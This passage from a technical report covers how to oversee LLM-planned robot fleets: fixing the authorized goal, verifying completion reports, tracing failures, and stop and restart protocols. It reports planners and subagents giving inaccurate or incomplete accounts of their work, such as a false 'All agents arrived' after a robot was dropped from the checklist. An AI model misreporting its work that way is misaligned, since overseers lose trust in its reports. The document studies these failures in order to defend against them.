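| Full history instead of a rebuilt state | 83.1% |
| No standing patrol protocol | 93.1% |
| Complete system with GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.9% |
| Complete system with GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.9% |

All versions used Claude Sonnet 5.0 unless the table names another model. The 14 groups contained about 35 people on average, so the lead over SPINE-HT is roughly three people per run. The size of this lead is uncertain because there were only five runs.

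A version based on CoMuRoS rescued just 32.5 percent. The planner repeatedly concluded that exploring was unnecessary because the robots had already seen every region once, although new people kept appearing. The comparison is harsh on CoMuRoS, because the researchers had rebuilt only parts of it and its designers hadn't made it for endless missions, but it shows that a search can stop even when nobody has cancelled it.

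Observation ages helped prevent this. In one case, they showed that a region had gone unobserved for 202 steps of 100 seconds each, or more than five hours. The planner put all three drones on patrol, and they found the last group. Without the ages, the planner's input showed only that no region was unexplored. It gave the drones other work, and the group was not found.

Removing the history hurt in MAGMA-Bench, where the model lost its older messages and got nothing in their place. It helped here, probably because the planner got an up-to-date account of the whole mission instead. The approach works only if that account contains everything that matters. A map can show an unsearched bay, but the rule about forcing doors has to be in the fixed part of the prompt.

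Mendoza and colleagues have run the system only in simulation, and they leave human input and mid-mission changes to future work. Their results therefore show a way to keep pursuing a fixed goal, but not how to tell an authorized change to that goal from drift.

### Holding the fleet to the authorized goal

For that, the software needs a record of what the operator authorized. In the invented plant it could look like this:

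```
{"goal_version": 1,
 "operator_words": "check the north hall for people and
                    keep everyone away from the leak",
 "confirmed": ["search all 12 bays",
               "'everyone' means people, not robots"],
 "rules": ["ask before forcing a door"],
 "ask_again_if": ["fewer than 10 robots are searching",
                  "a bay drops out of the plan",
                  "a new kind of task appears"],
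 "compare_every_minutes": 10}
```

The overseer can then follow four steps.

1. **Keep the authorized goal in fixed text.** The software stores the record outside the planner's summary and copies it unchanged into every prompt. The planner can't edit it. The record includes the operator's own words because a paraphrase could preserve a misreading.
2. **Compare the current tasks with it at set intervals.** A program counts the robots working on each part of the goal and lists every interrupted task and every bay that no robot has seen recently. It compares them with the authorized version, not the previous plan.
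3. **Expire old briefs.** Each brief carries a goal version and an expiry time. When the goal changes, the software replaces or cancels every brief that depended on the old version and waits for each robot to acknowledge it.
4. **Require new authorization past a stated change.** If a new plan crosses one of the limits in the record, the software holds it and asks the operator.

Good evidence supports the fixed text, at least in software. When Wang and colleagues had a small model copy the user's constraints into a separate list, more than 90 percent survived, and agents complied with 93 to 96 percent of them in the tests. Chen put the rule back after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. Some agent designs already do something similar. *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task beside each new summary, and *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) gives it to every lower-level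 planner, which should also limit what is lost at each handoff. A model can still break a rule it has just read, so the dispatch gate should also enforce any rule that code can check, such as the one about doors.

The comparison needs to run on a timer because if the planner fails to send a walker back to bay 7, there is no command for the gate to refuse. The ten-minute interval is an invented figure. The actual interval should be short enough that the fleet still has time to make up a missed search.

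A second language model could help check whether a new task serves the goal, since code can count robots and bays but may not be able to make that judgment. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate agent to supervise others and steer them back when they drift. In a fleet, such a checker should probably get the authorized goal and the current tasks but not the planner's history, which could lead it to drift in the same way.

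When its brief expires, a robot should finish what it has started, such as leading someone out, as it would if an authorization expired. But a robot that is guarding a door can request a new brief. The expiry time is mainly for robots that the software can't reach with a replacement.

The limits in the record determine how often the operator has to decide. With 14 robots searching at the start, the planner can move two walkers to the leak, and then two more, without approval. The next move would leave eight searching, so the software holds it for the operator's approval. The request should show the total so that the operator can see the drift, as in "Move two more walkers to the leak? Eight of the original 14 would still be searching." A stricter limit would catch the change sooner but give the operator more requests to review.

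If the operator agrees, the software records goal version 2, with an authorization as narrow as the one for forcing a door, and uses that version for later comparisons. It should still show version 1 alongside version 2. Otherwise the operator could approve one small change after another until almost no robots were searching.

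## Verifying what the robots did and tracing failures

In one simulated run by Tuzov and colleagues, the path-planning software reported "All agents arrived" while robot 0, which the operator had asked for, was still at its starting position. The software had replanned partway through and dropped robot 0 from the set of robots whose arrival it was checking. It gave the report because all the remaining robots had arrived.

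The final chat record marked the mission as unsuccessful, and we can't tell from one run how often this happens. But any system that replans can shorten its own checklist in the same way. If the planner in the invented plant drops bay 11 from its plan because rubble blocks the entrance, it can then accurately report that the robots have searched every bay in the plan, even though the injured worker is still lying in bay 11.

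An overseer should therefore check the outcome against the original request, using evidence that the component reporting success didn't produce.

### Comparing the outcome with the request

Tuzov and colleagues recommend separately listing the robots that were requested, planned, skipped and arrived, along with any destinations the software changed, so that omissions are visible. A similar list for the plant could show 12 bays requested, 11 planned, 1 skipped and 11 searched. Bay 11 should stay on the list as unfinished until a robot searches it or the operator agrees to leave it out.

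Checking a result against the brief isn't enough, because the brief may already be wrong. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), planners passed factual questions to subagents that searched the web. One question was about the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The planner, GPT-5, asked its subagent about a song with the same title, and the subagent correctly answered 2015, which matched the brief but was wrong for the user.

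The evidence also has to be independent of the components being checked. In the simulation by Tuzov and colleagues, a separate program sampled the robots' positions five times a second and used them to determine whether a robot had visited a place, regardless of what the other components reported. But the simulator supplied the true positions, whereas a physical robot usually estimates its own. If it confuses bay 3 with bay 4, its completion report and its track on the map will both be wrong.

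For the invented plant, the operator could look for evidence like this:

| Claim | Evidence that could share the mistake | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is in bay 4 | The walker's own detection software | A drone's heat camera |
| The walker is at the north door | Its own position estimate | Another robot's view of the door |
| Door N3 is shut | The arm finished its closing movement | A contact sensor on the door |
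| The survivor is outside | The planner's task list | The fire crew at the fence |

Confirmation from a second walker with the same detection software is weaker evidence than confirmation from a drone with a heat camera, because both walkers could miss a person covered in dust.

### What the planner doesn't hear

A planner often receives only the executor's final message. Stojanovska and colleagues tested how much this hurts performance with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on lists of simple facts such as books' release years and countries' growth rates. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In the others, a planner sent questions to subagents running the same model and received only their final answers.

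Websites often blocked the agents from opening a page. Single agents still answered about 73 percent of the affected items correctly, compared with 54 percent when the planner had to delegate and 52 percent when it could choose whether to delegate.

A single agent can see that a page is blocked and try another source. In one delegated case, the planner told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked access. The subagent didn't report this, so the planner kept sending requests that were blocked too. The researchers say only that this loss of information "may contribute" to the lower accuracy. Delegation also did somewhat worse overall, especially on recent facts, and the blocked items weren't necessarily the same in each setup.

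Telling executors to report failures had mixed results. On the recent growth rates task, the instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy when it had to delegate from 35 to 44 percent, still far below the 89 percent it scored as a single agent. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy fell from 73 to 64 percent.

A summary can also leave out reasons to doubt a claim. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found that a weaker subagent summarizing a record for a stronger planner often left out signs that the record had no proper source.

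Ordinary code, rather than the robot's language model, can fill in the most important parts of a completion report. For "search bay 4", these could be the share of the floor the camera covered, the sharpness of the images, any route the walker couldn't take, and a link to the video. If the report shows that the camera covered 90 percent of the floor but the images were blurred, the operator has a reason to send another robot.

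The code should also report a failure as soon as it happens. Later in the run with the missing robot, one component refused to complete a formation, and the component waiting for it detected the failure only when its time limit expired.

### How many reports to check

The operator probably can't afford to repeat every search, but can inspect a random sample. Suppose all 20 robots report that they have finished, and f of those reports are false. If the operator inspects n robots' work, the chance of finding at least one false report is

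1 − C(20 − f, n) ÷ C(20, n)

The fraction is the chance that every inspected report is true. With 2 false reports and 5 inspections, it is 8,568 ÷ 15,504, or 55 percent, so the operator finds at least one false report 45 percent of the time.

| False reports among 20 | Inspect 5 | Inspect 10 | Inspect 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% | 95% |
| 4 | 72% | 96% | 99.9% |

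These figures are correct only if inspecting a false report always reveals that it is false. If it does so only four times out of five, the chances with 2 false reports drop to 37 percent for 5 inspections and 65 percent for 10.

Ten inspections include both false reports only 24 percent of the time, so a spot check is better at showing whether the operator can trust the reports than at clearing the building. If the check finds a false report, the operator should look for other robots with the same problem instead of drawing another random sample. For example, if dust blinded one walker at the west end, the operator should recheck every walker that went there.

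The operator might always recheck the most important areas, such as the bays where people were working before the explosion, and randomly sample the rest. Ordinary code should draw the sample, because a planner that chooses which reports to inspect could repeatedly skip reports it has wrongly treated as accurate.

### Which agent, and which step?

Once a check shows that a mission failed, somebody has to work out which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. The MAST labels describe whole runs, so they can't be used to identify the step.

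*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark for tracing failures. It contains 220 failed runs from three software systems: one that assembles a new team of agents for each task, one with a fixed team under a central planner, and a coding agent whose parts count as separate components. Each run comes with everything the agents read and wrote, and a copy of the system that investigators can run again.

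Three experts looked for the decisive step in each run, the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. They attributed the failure to the component that acted at that step. A mistake doesn't count as decisive if another component still has the job of catching it. Suppose a walker with a dusty lens wrongly reports that bay 4 is empty. If the planner's job includes checking blurred searches, the decisive step is the planner accepting the report. If no component has that job, the decisive step is probably the walker's report.

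Chen and colleagues then had language models do the experts' job. The table gives results when the model had the correct answer to the original task.

| What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |
| Full logs | 66% | 30% |
| Full logs, plus reruns | 67% | 33% |

Full logs helped most with finding the step. Without the correct answer, accuracy with full logs fell to 59 percent for identifying the agent and 26 percent for identifying the step. Investigators at the plant would also lack the correct answer if they didn't yet know whether anyone had been in the hall.

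The main tests used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so newer ones may do better. But the task is hard for people too. The experts' first labels had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The results for Magentic-One, the fixed team with a central planner, are the most relevant to a fleet. Its decisive steps were concentrated early in the run, where the model was worst at finding them. The model identified 8 percent of those in the first third of the run, 19 percent in the middle third and 52 percent in the last. An early planning mistake may cause no visible trouble until much later, after other agents have made their own mistakes. If a fleet's planner misread "everyone" in the first minute, the failure would be hard to trace for the same reason.

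An overseer can use these tools to list possible causes of a failure, but shouldn't repair anything based on that list alone. Even with full logs, the model identified the wrong agent in about one run out of three.

### Is it usually the planner's fault?

In TraceElephant, planners were responsible for 18 to 29 percent of failures, depending on the system. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributed an average of 67.7 percent of failures in four other multi-agent setups to planners. An owner might buy better robots based on the first study but replace the planner based on the second.

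Differences between the systems don't seem large enough to explain this. Both studies include a team modelled on Magentic-One, and the planner's share was at least 64 percent in every system that Zhu and colleagues tested. The tasks also overlap, since both studies drew on GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of research and web tasks. Tasks do matter somewhat, as the share rose to 79 percent in a system that had to combine facts from several sources. But the shares vary by only 11 percentage points within one study and about 15 within the other, while the gap between the studies is at least 35.

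The labels are a more likely explanation. Zhu and colleagues used only two categories, attributing planning and routing errors to the planner and tool errors to the executors. If an executor opens the right page but misreads it, the error fits neither category well. TraceElephant's experts could choose among all the components in a system.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that a planner can make up for an executor's error by taking on extra work. In the plant, the planner might notice the blurred search of bay 4, send another walker, and then lose track of bay 7. The planner makes the final mistake, although a dusty lens started the trouble. The researchers say this partly explains planners' high share. But TraceElephant's rule about missed chances to recover should also count against planners, which makes its low figure harder to explain.

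Different models or software settings could explain some of the gap. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many failures they labelled or how often their annotators agreed, so their average is hard to assess. The clearest test would be to label the same failed runs under both sets of rules.

The disagreement may matter less for a fleet, because a planner's mistake can reach many robots. Suppose that in 100 failed missions, each executor fault spoils one robot's task and each planner fault spoils all 20. If the planner causes 20 of the failures, it accounts for 400 of the 480 spoiled tasks, or 83 percent. If it causes 68, it accounts for 98 percent of the spoiled tasks. Even the lower share would justify checking the planner first.

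### Seeing, planning and moving

Robots add causes of failure that software teams don't have. An investigator can start by separating faults of perception, planning and execution.

Any of the three kinds of fault could explain why the invented fleet missed the worker in bay 11:

| Fault | What went wrong | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Dust hid the worker from the camera | The walker entered the bay, but its images are blurred |
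| Planning | The planner never assigned the bay | The bay is in the request but in no brief |
| Execution | The walker slipped on the rubble | The brief includes the bay, but the walker stopped outside |

A failure may not begin where it appears. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists common failures in simulated teams where each robot had its own language model and the robots elected a leader. In one example, a drone asked a fixed arm to open a fridge that the arm couldn't reach. A log would record a failed movement, but a better arm controller wouldn't have helped. In other runs, two robots went for the same object and disrupted each other's grasp. Investigators can ask whether a working robot of the same type could have carried out the command. If not, they should look at the plan.

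Some planning faults produce no failed action. Yu and colleagues describe a run of an earlier centralized system in which the planner misjudged the team's progress and all the robots stood idle while an object was still missing. An alarm triggered only by failed skills would not have gone off.

Feedback about the results of actions also matters during the mission. When Yu and colleagues removed it from their system, success on unchanging simulated tasks fell from 85 to 52 percent, the largest drop from removing any single part.

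Investigators can rerun a planner's decision, but they have only recordings of the physical part of a failure, such as an explosion. In TraceElephant, the rerun method corrected the suspected mistake and checked whether the next three steps improved. An investigator at the plant could give the planner its recorded input again, replacing "bay 4 is empty" with "bay 4 was not visible", and see whether it sends a second walker. A language model can answer differently each time, so the investigator should run both the original and the edited input several times.

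### What the log has to hold

In the TraceElephant experiments by Chen and colleagues, the model traced failures to the right step 30 percent of the time with full logs, but 19 percent of the time when the agents' inputs were removed. Without those inputs, a log of messages shows the order of events but not what each agent knew when it acted.

A fleet's log should hold at least the following:

| Record | What an investigator can learn |
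|---|---|
| The operator's words, every plan version and every authorization | Whether a bay was missing from the start or disappeared later |
| Everything the planner and each robot's model read before a decision | Whether the planner knew about the dusty lens |
| Every brief, command, gate refusal and completion report | Where a detail or a warning got lost |
| Raw sensor data, positions and the result of each skill | Whether the walker was in bay 4 and could see |
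| What the operator's screen showed, and for how long | Whether the operator could have noticed the problem |
| Exact versions of models, prompts, maps and code | Whether the fault is still in the system |
| Times from synchronized clocks | Whether a warning came before or after the command |

Recording versions is easy to get wrong. All 18 selected simulation runs by Tuzov and colleagues used code with changes that nobody had saved as a numbered version, so the version in the log doesn't fully identify the software that ran. Two earlier runs have no record of the planner's decisions, and the public archive lacks recordings of the two runs that the researchers replaced. The researchers disclose all of this. After a death, gaps like these could leave investigators unable to tell whether a later repair fixed the cause.

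Limited storage is rarely a good reason to record less. If each of the 20 robots records video at 4 megabits per second, a two-hour mission produces about 72 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Sending that much over a damaged network may be impossible, so each robot should store its own video and send short reports and sample images during the mission. If a robot is lost, the team will still have the reports and images it sent.

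A separate program should write the log, and the planner should have no way to change it. Investigators can ask the planner why it left out bay 11, and should record the answer. But the planner generates that answer when asked, so it may sound convincing without describing what caused the decision.

### Who answers for a plan the operator couldn't assess?

Suppose the operator approved the plan that left out bays 9 to 12, and the worker in bay 11 died. Under TraceElephant's rule, the approval could be the decisive step, because the operator was supposed to catch the mistake and the mission could still have succeeded. The rule may be a good way to find a step to improve, but using it to assign blame would let a designer shift the blame for every planner error to the operator by adding an approval button.

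There is still a serious case for holding the operator responsible. The operator wrote the request, knew what it meant and was the last person who could have stopped the plan. An operator who can't assess a plan can refuse it or ask for a clearer one. Fire commanders regularly make decisions with incomplete information, and people expect them to answer for them. If approving a plan carried no responsibility, operators would have less reason to read it. The companies that made the planner, the robots and the screen could also blame one another after a disaster, and the worker's family might never get an answer.

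The case against blaming the operator is that people are responsible only for what they could have known and controlled. An operator with 20 seconds and a summary that doesn't mention the missing bays could know little about the problem and do little about it. When people are trapped, refusing the plan delays help, because the robots stay outside while the planner writes another one. Careful people also miss hidden faults, as most participants did in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Other people decided what the operator's screen would show and how many robots one operator would supervise. If the operator takes the blame, those people have little reason to change either decision for the next operator.

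The second argument is stronger when the operator really couldn't have assessed the plan. But that has to be shown, or anyone who approved a plan without reading it could say the same. The log provides part of the evidence:

| What the log shows | Who has the most to explain |
|---|---|
| The missing bays were at the top of the summary, nothing else was waiting, and the operator approved in two seconds | The operator |
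| The summary never mentioned the missing bays | The designers of the summary |
| The summary listed them, but 27 other requests were waiting | Whoever decided how many robots one operator would supervise |
| The operator objected, and a superior ordered the approval | The superior |

A drill can provide the rest, by having other trained operators review the same plan on the same screen, with the same time limit and queue. If 13 out of 20 notice the missing bays, an operator could reasonably have assessed the plan, and the one who approved it should explain why. If only one notices, blaming the operator makes little sense. A poor result is stronger evidence than a good one, because the drill is less stressful than the mission was: participants know that nobody will die.

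Courts may divide responsibility differently, and compensation rules vary between countries. The design duties in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act support considering whether others besides the operator are responsible, but they don't determine who must pay compensation for a death.

The fleet's owner can settle part of the question before a mission by writing down which decisions the operator is expected to assess. If drills show that operators can't assess a certain kind of plan, the owner should either stop using such plans or formally accept responsibility for the risk, instead of asking the operator to click "approve".

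## Stopping the fleet and running it without the planner

When an operator notices halfway through a mission that no robot is searching bays 9 to 12, the first job is to stop whatever is going wrong without making things worse. Finding out who or what is at fault can wait. No single way of stopping is safe for all 20 robots.

### Four kinds of stop

"Stop" can mean any of these:

| Stop | What the robot does | Main risk |
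|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | Drops its current task and waits for another | Leaves a job half done, such as a door half open |
| Hold position | Stays where it is, hovering or balancing if it has to | Drains its battery and may block other robots |
| Return to a safe place | Travels to a spot chosen in advance | The route may have become dangerous |
| Cut power | Switches its motors off | Anything that needs power to stay up falls |

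The safest way to stop a robot depends largely on whether it needs power to stay in the air. A drone that loses power in flight will fall, possibly onto the person it was looking for, so a drone told to stop should hover briefly, then land or fly back while it still has enough charge. Wheeled vehicles can also run out of charge while they wait. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reported that this happened to Waymo cars caught in gridlock in San Francisco, and that they blocked traffic.

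A rover on level ground needs no power to stay where it is, so it can brake and then switch off its motors. On a ramp, this is safe only if the brakes lock without power.

A humanoid carrying a load is harder to stop. It needs power to balance, so cutting the power would make it fall with the load. Freezing in mid-step could also make it fall. It should usually put both feet down, lower the load to the floor and crouch before it switches off. But if it is crushing someone's hand, it has to let go immediately.

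One stop button can still work for the whole fleet if it triggers a routine stored on each robot and written for that type of machine. Each robot also needs a switch on its body so someone standing next to it can cut the power.

### From the stop order to the restart

The button should connect to ordinary code, since the planner may be the part that has failed. In the invented plant, a fleet stop could work like this:

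1. **Someone orders the stop.** The operator, any firefighter on site or the software that monitors safety limits can do this. The planner can too, but only the operator can restart the fleet.
2. **The dispatch gate closes.** It refuses all new commands and raises a counter, the stop number, from 6 to 7.
3. **The software broadcasts the stop.** It repeats the message, with the new stop number, until every robot has acknowledged it.
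4. **Robots that lose contact stop themselves.** Each one follows its stored routine.
5. **The map marks every robot that hasn't acknowledged the stop.** The crew treats those robots as still moving.

Repeating the stop message makes it much more likely that every robot receives it. Suppose 30 percent of messages fail to get through in the damaged building. If the software sends the stop message once, the chance that at least one of the 20 robots misses it is 99.9 percent. If it sends the message five times, the chance that at least one robot misses all five falls to about 5 percent. This assumes that the losses are independent, but a walker behind a thick concrete wall may miss all five.

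That walker needs a rule for what to do when it stops receiving signals. The control software can send every robot a short signal, called a heartbeat, once a second, and a robot that receives none for a set time starts its stop routine. If 30 percent of heartbeats are lost, as before, a limit of five missed heartbeats would cause about 245 needless stops across the fleet in two hours. A limit of ten would cause fewer than one on average, but a robot moving at 1 metre per second could travel about 10 metres before it stopped. If that is too far, the robots need a better radio link or a lower speed.

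Delays also affect where the robots stop. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, simulated robots moving at 0.5 metres per second with a ten-second delay in each direction. A moving robot was already 5 metres beyond its position on the operator's screen, and would travel another 5 metres before a stop command reached it. An operator who waited until a robot appeared to be at the edge of a hole would be too late to stop it.

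Restarting needs as much care as stopping, because old commands can survive a stop. A walker might still have "force door N3" in its queue. Each command should include the stop number, and robots should refuse any command with a lower number than the latest they have received. This doesn't protect a robot that never received the stop, so a robot that stops because it is receiving no messages should also empty its queue.

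Before any robot moves again, each one reports its position, charge and load. Ordinary code lists the interrupted tasks, because the planners in MAGMA-Bench often failed to resume theirs. The planner then writes a new plan from the authorized goal and the current map, and the operator approves it. Authorizations from before the stop no longer count. The robots should restart a few at a time, so that any remaining fault affects three robots instead of 20.

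### When robotaxis stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it affected at least 100 cars (Reuters, 2026). The service had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

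According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article published 100 days later, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk" routine of stopping where they were. Many stopped on ring roads and other main routes, and several drivers couldn't avoid them in time and hit them from behind. Police reported no injuries.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated road. Customer service didn't answer the passenger's calls, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software, and that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

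Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service returned to three outlying districts in August, after four months. In one of them, people could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. By early September, Baidu still hadn't disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. The lost connection is a plausible explanation, but Baidu hasn't confirmed it in detail.

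The outage also had effects outside Wuhan. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported in July that China was authorizing robotaxis again after a suspension of several months. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle the situation safely with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

More staff to answer requests might have helped in the San Francisco power cut, but not in Wuhan if the connection had failed. Stopping in place may be an acceptable default for one car on a quiet street, but it becomes a common-cause failure when 100 cars do it together. The invented fleet would have the same problem if 12 walkers sat down wherever they lost contact, since some would be in doorways that survivors need. A better default would be for the robots to move out of doorways and exit routes before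 stopping.

### Giving a swarm time to settle

After a stop, an operator who sends a swarm one correction after another can make it perform worse. Walker and colleagues use the term neglect benevolence for cases where a swarm performs better if its operator leaves it alone for a while after a command so that it can stabilize. The fan-out formula is based on the opposite assumption, that a robot performs worse the longer its operator neglects it.

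The effect comes from how a swarm agrees on what to do. In the experiment, an operator steered 40 simulated robots around an open area to find 40 coloured targets. When the operator sent a direction, each robot misjudged it by a random amount. The robots then corrected these errors by averaging their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds. Each new direction introduced new errors, so the averaging had to start again.

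Suppose, for illustration, that each command leaves the robots' headings 80 degrees apart, and that the robots then average their headings every two seconds, halving the gap each time. After ten seconds, the gap is 2.5 degrees. If an operator sends a new direction every four seconds, the gap never falls below 20 degrees.

Walker and colleagues had 21 people complete three missions each, in random order. One had no delay, one had a ten-second delay in each direction, and one had the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

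| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction commands sent | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The connectivity score is higher when the swarm is harder to split into separate groups. The delay made people wait to see what each command did, so the swarm held together better, but people found fewer targets. With the predictive display, they found about as many targets as without a delay, while sending roughly a third fewer commands.

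This is good evidence that waiting helps a swarm stay together, but weaker evidence that it helps the mission. The researchers never told people how long to wait, so the delay could have affected the results in other ways. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) later found that people can learn to time their commands almost optimally, and that displays showing how far the swarm has settled can help.

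Robots under a central planner don't usually agree on directions this way, so the result applies mainly to groups that the planner has left to follow local rules. In an emergency, the operator should still stop the robots immediately, then take time to choose the next command.

### When doing nothing beats steering

In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues tested whether people improve a swarm's performance by steering it. In five-minute simulated missions, 32 participants directed between 50 and 200 robots to collect information from objects that kept appearing. Participants could either select groups of robots and change their behaviour or place beacons that changed the behaviour of any robot nearby. The researchers also ran swarms with no operator.

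With 100 robots, people averaged 779 points when they selected robots and 627 when they used beacons. A simple autonomous swarm averaged 847. Its robots moved at random until they sensed an object, then went to it and stayed until they had collected everything.

That comparison puts the participants at a disadvantage, because their robots didn't seek out objects automatically. The researchers estimated that reproducing this behaviour with beacons would take about 225 actions per mission, or one every 1.3 seconds. Participants gave 39 instructions with beacons and 56 with selection.

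A fairer comparison is with robots that only moved at random, as they would if the operator launched them and then did nothing. On the open map, even these robots did significantly better than the ones people steered. On the three most complicated maps, the difference was not significant. Steering looked more useful around obstacles, where people who selected robots averaged 719 points, compared with 695 for the object-seeking swarm.

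Hussein and Abbass (2018) cite this study in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* to support giving people supervisory roles instead of low-level control. Practice may narrow the gap, though. Someone who had helped program the system came close to the object-seeking swarm's score on the open map by selecting robots. Participants who gave more instructions when selecting robots also tended to score slightly higher, so the results don't show that every extra command does harm.

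They suggest that an operator in a hurry change the robots' goal instead of steering each robot. In the plant, the instruction "search bays 9 to 12 next" uses what the operator knows about the request. Dragging six walkers around a map one at a time replaces the robots' navigation with the operator's, which may well be worse. The exception is when the operator can sense an obstacle or danger that the robots can't.

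### Running on local rules

If the planner crashes or the operator switches it off, the robots can still do useful work by following local rules. Some of the swarms without an operator in the foraging study did this with simulated forces. Other robots and obstacles push each robot away, and objects of interest pull it closer. The strength of each push or pull is

k ÷ r²

where r is the distance and k sets how much that kind of object matters. A robot adds up the forces and moves in the resulting direction. The robots spread out without anyone assigning them places, because wherever they are crowded, they push one another apart. On the map with cluttered obstacles, the two versions of this method did far better than the human operators and the other autonomous swarms.

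In the invented plant, the walkers could spread through the north hall this way, avoid solvent, and sit down beside anyone they find and flash a light. The search could continue if any one computer failed. The walkers might reach bay 11, since they wouldn't have the planner's list of eight bays. Mendoza and colleagues gave their drones a related patrol protocol.

Without the planner, the fleet would lose the ability to make judgments about the mission. With only local rules, the walkers can't determine that a sagging roof matters more than an unsearched office, or that a new message from the fire crew has changed the goal. The rules also can't show what their author forgot. If no rule covers a locked door, the walkers will keep turning away from it, and the operator may not find out that there is a room behind it. Local rules therefore suit a short list of tasks that people have chosen in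 advance, such as searching, relaying messages and leaving the building.

### Half-broken robots

A swarm has no central computer that can fail, but one failed robot can still hold back the rest. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* with ten small robots that moved together towards an infrared beacon. They made one or two robots fail and measured how long the others took to get away from them, repeating each case ten times.

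| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to move past the same spot) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors but working signals | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors but working signals | 1,279 seconds, in the 6 runs where the swarm reached the beacon |

The other robots treated a dead robot as an obstacle and went around it. They kept turning back towards a robot that couldn't move but was still signalling, because it looked like a member of the group. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs.

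Adding robots makes this worse, because a larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated that N robots need 87.9 × N seconds to get away from one that is partly broken. They then calculated the chance that at least 90 percent of the robots would keep working for that long, assuming each runs for an average of eight hours before failing.

A swarm of 40 robots takes 3,516 seconds, or about 59 minutes, to get away. The chance that a given robot fails in that time is 1 − e^(−59/480), or about 12 percent, so four or five failures are likely. The swarm can tolerate only four, so its reliability is about 0.5. A swarm of 20 has a reliability of about 0.9. If the robots ran three times as long between failures, a swarm of 70 could also reach about 0.9.

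These figures are for a task that robots can do only as a group. The 90 percent threshold comes from tests with ten robots, and every failure in the model is of the worst kind. In the plant, a walker that breaks down while searching alone might leave only one bay unsearched.

But a stop command can create the same problem. If a walker holds position while its software keeps broadcasting that it is covering bay 4, the others will stay away from a bay that nobody is searching. A stopped robot should therefore withdraw its claims on places and tasks but keep sending its location so that others can avoid it.

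### Outvoting a robot that sends false data

A faulty robot can also send plausible but false measurements. One protection is a trimmed average. If up to f robots may be wrong, the software collects at least 2f + 1 readings of the same thing, discards the f highest and f lowest, and averages the rest.

Suppose seven robots measure the gas at one doorway and report 12, 13, 13, 14, 15, 90 and 95 parts per million. The plain average is 36. If up to two sensors may be faulty, the software discards the two lowest and two highest readings and averages the other three, which gives 14. A false reading that is higher than every correct one is always discarded. If it were kept, the two discarded readings above it would also have to be false, which would mean three sensors were faulty. The same reasoning applies to false readings that are lower than every correct one.

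The method can discard a correct reading if the robots are in different places, because a walker beside the leak should measure more gas than one at the far end of the hall. The method also fails if more than f sensors share a fault, as they might if one batch had the wrong calibration.

The software can require several robots to agree before it accepts a sighting. In the experiment by Walker and colleagues, a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once. This rule was part of the task, not a safety measure, but it would also prevent five faulty robots from registering a false target. It would be a bad rule for finding survivors, because one walking robot may be the only robot that can see the worker in bay 11. A single report of a person should be enough to send another robot to look.

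### Repairing one task or the whole plan

Once the robots are moving again, software can handle a new fault in two ways. In local replanning, the robot with the problem finds another way to do its own task. In global replanning, the planner reconsiders which robot does which task. He et al. tested both methods by moving or removing objects while physical robots were working.

| Task | Replanning | Fault detected | Suitable new plan | Robot carried out the recovery | Whole task finished |
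|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | Local | 90% | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Tidying a table | Local | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Putting an object in a drawer | Local | 90% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Putting a basket on a shelf | Global | 90% | 100% | 89% | 40% |

The system could nearly always detect the fault and write a suitable new plan, but it often failed to finish the task. Some mistakes left nothing to recover, as when a tower of blocks collapsed. The tasks were different, and the robots shelved the basket in only 60 percent of runs even without interference, so the table doesn't show that global replanning works less well.

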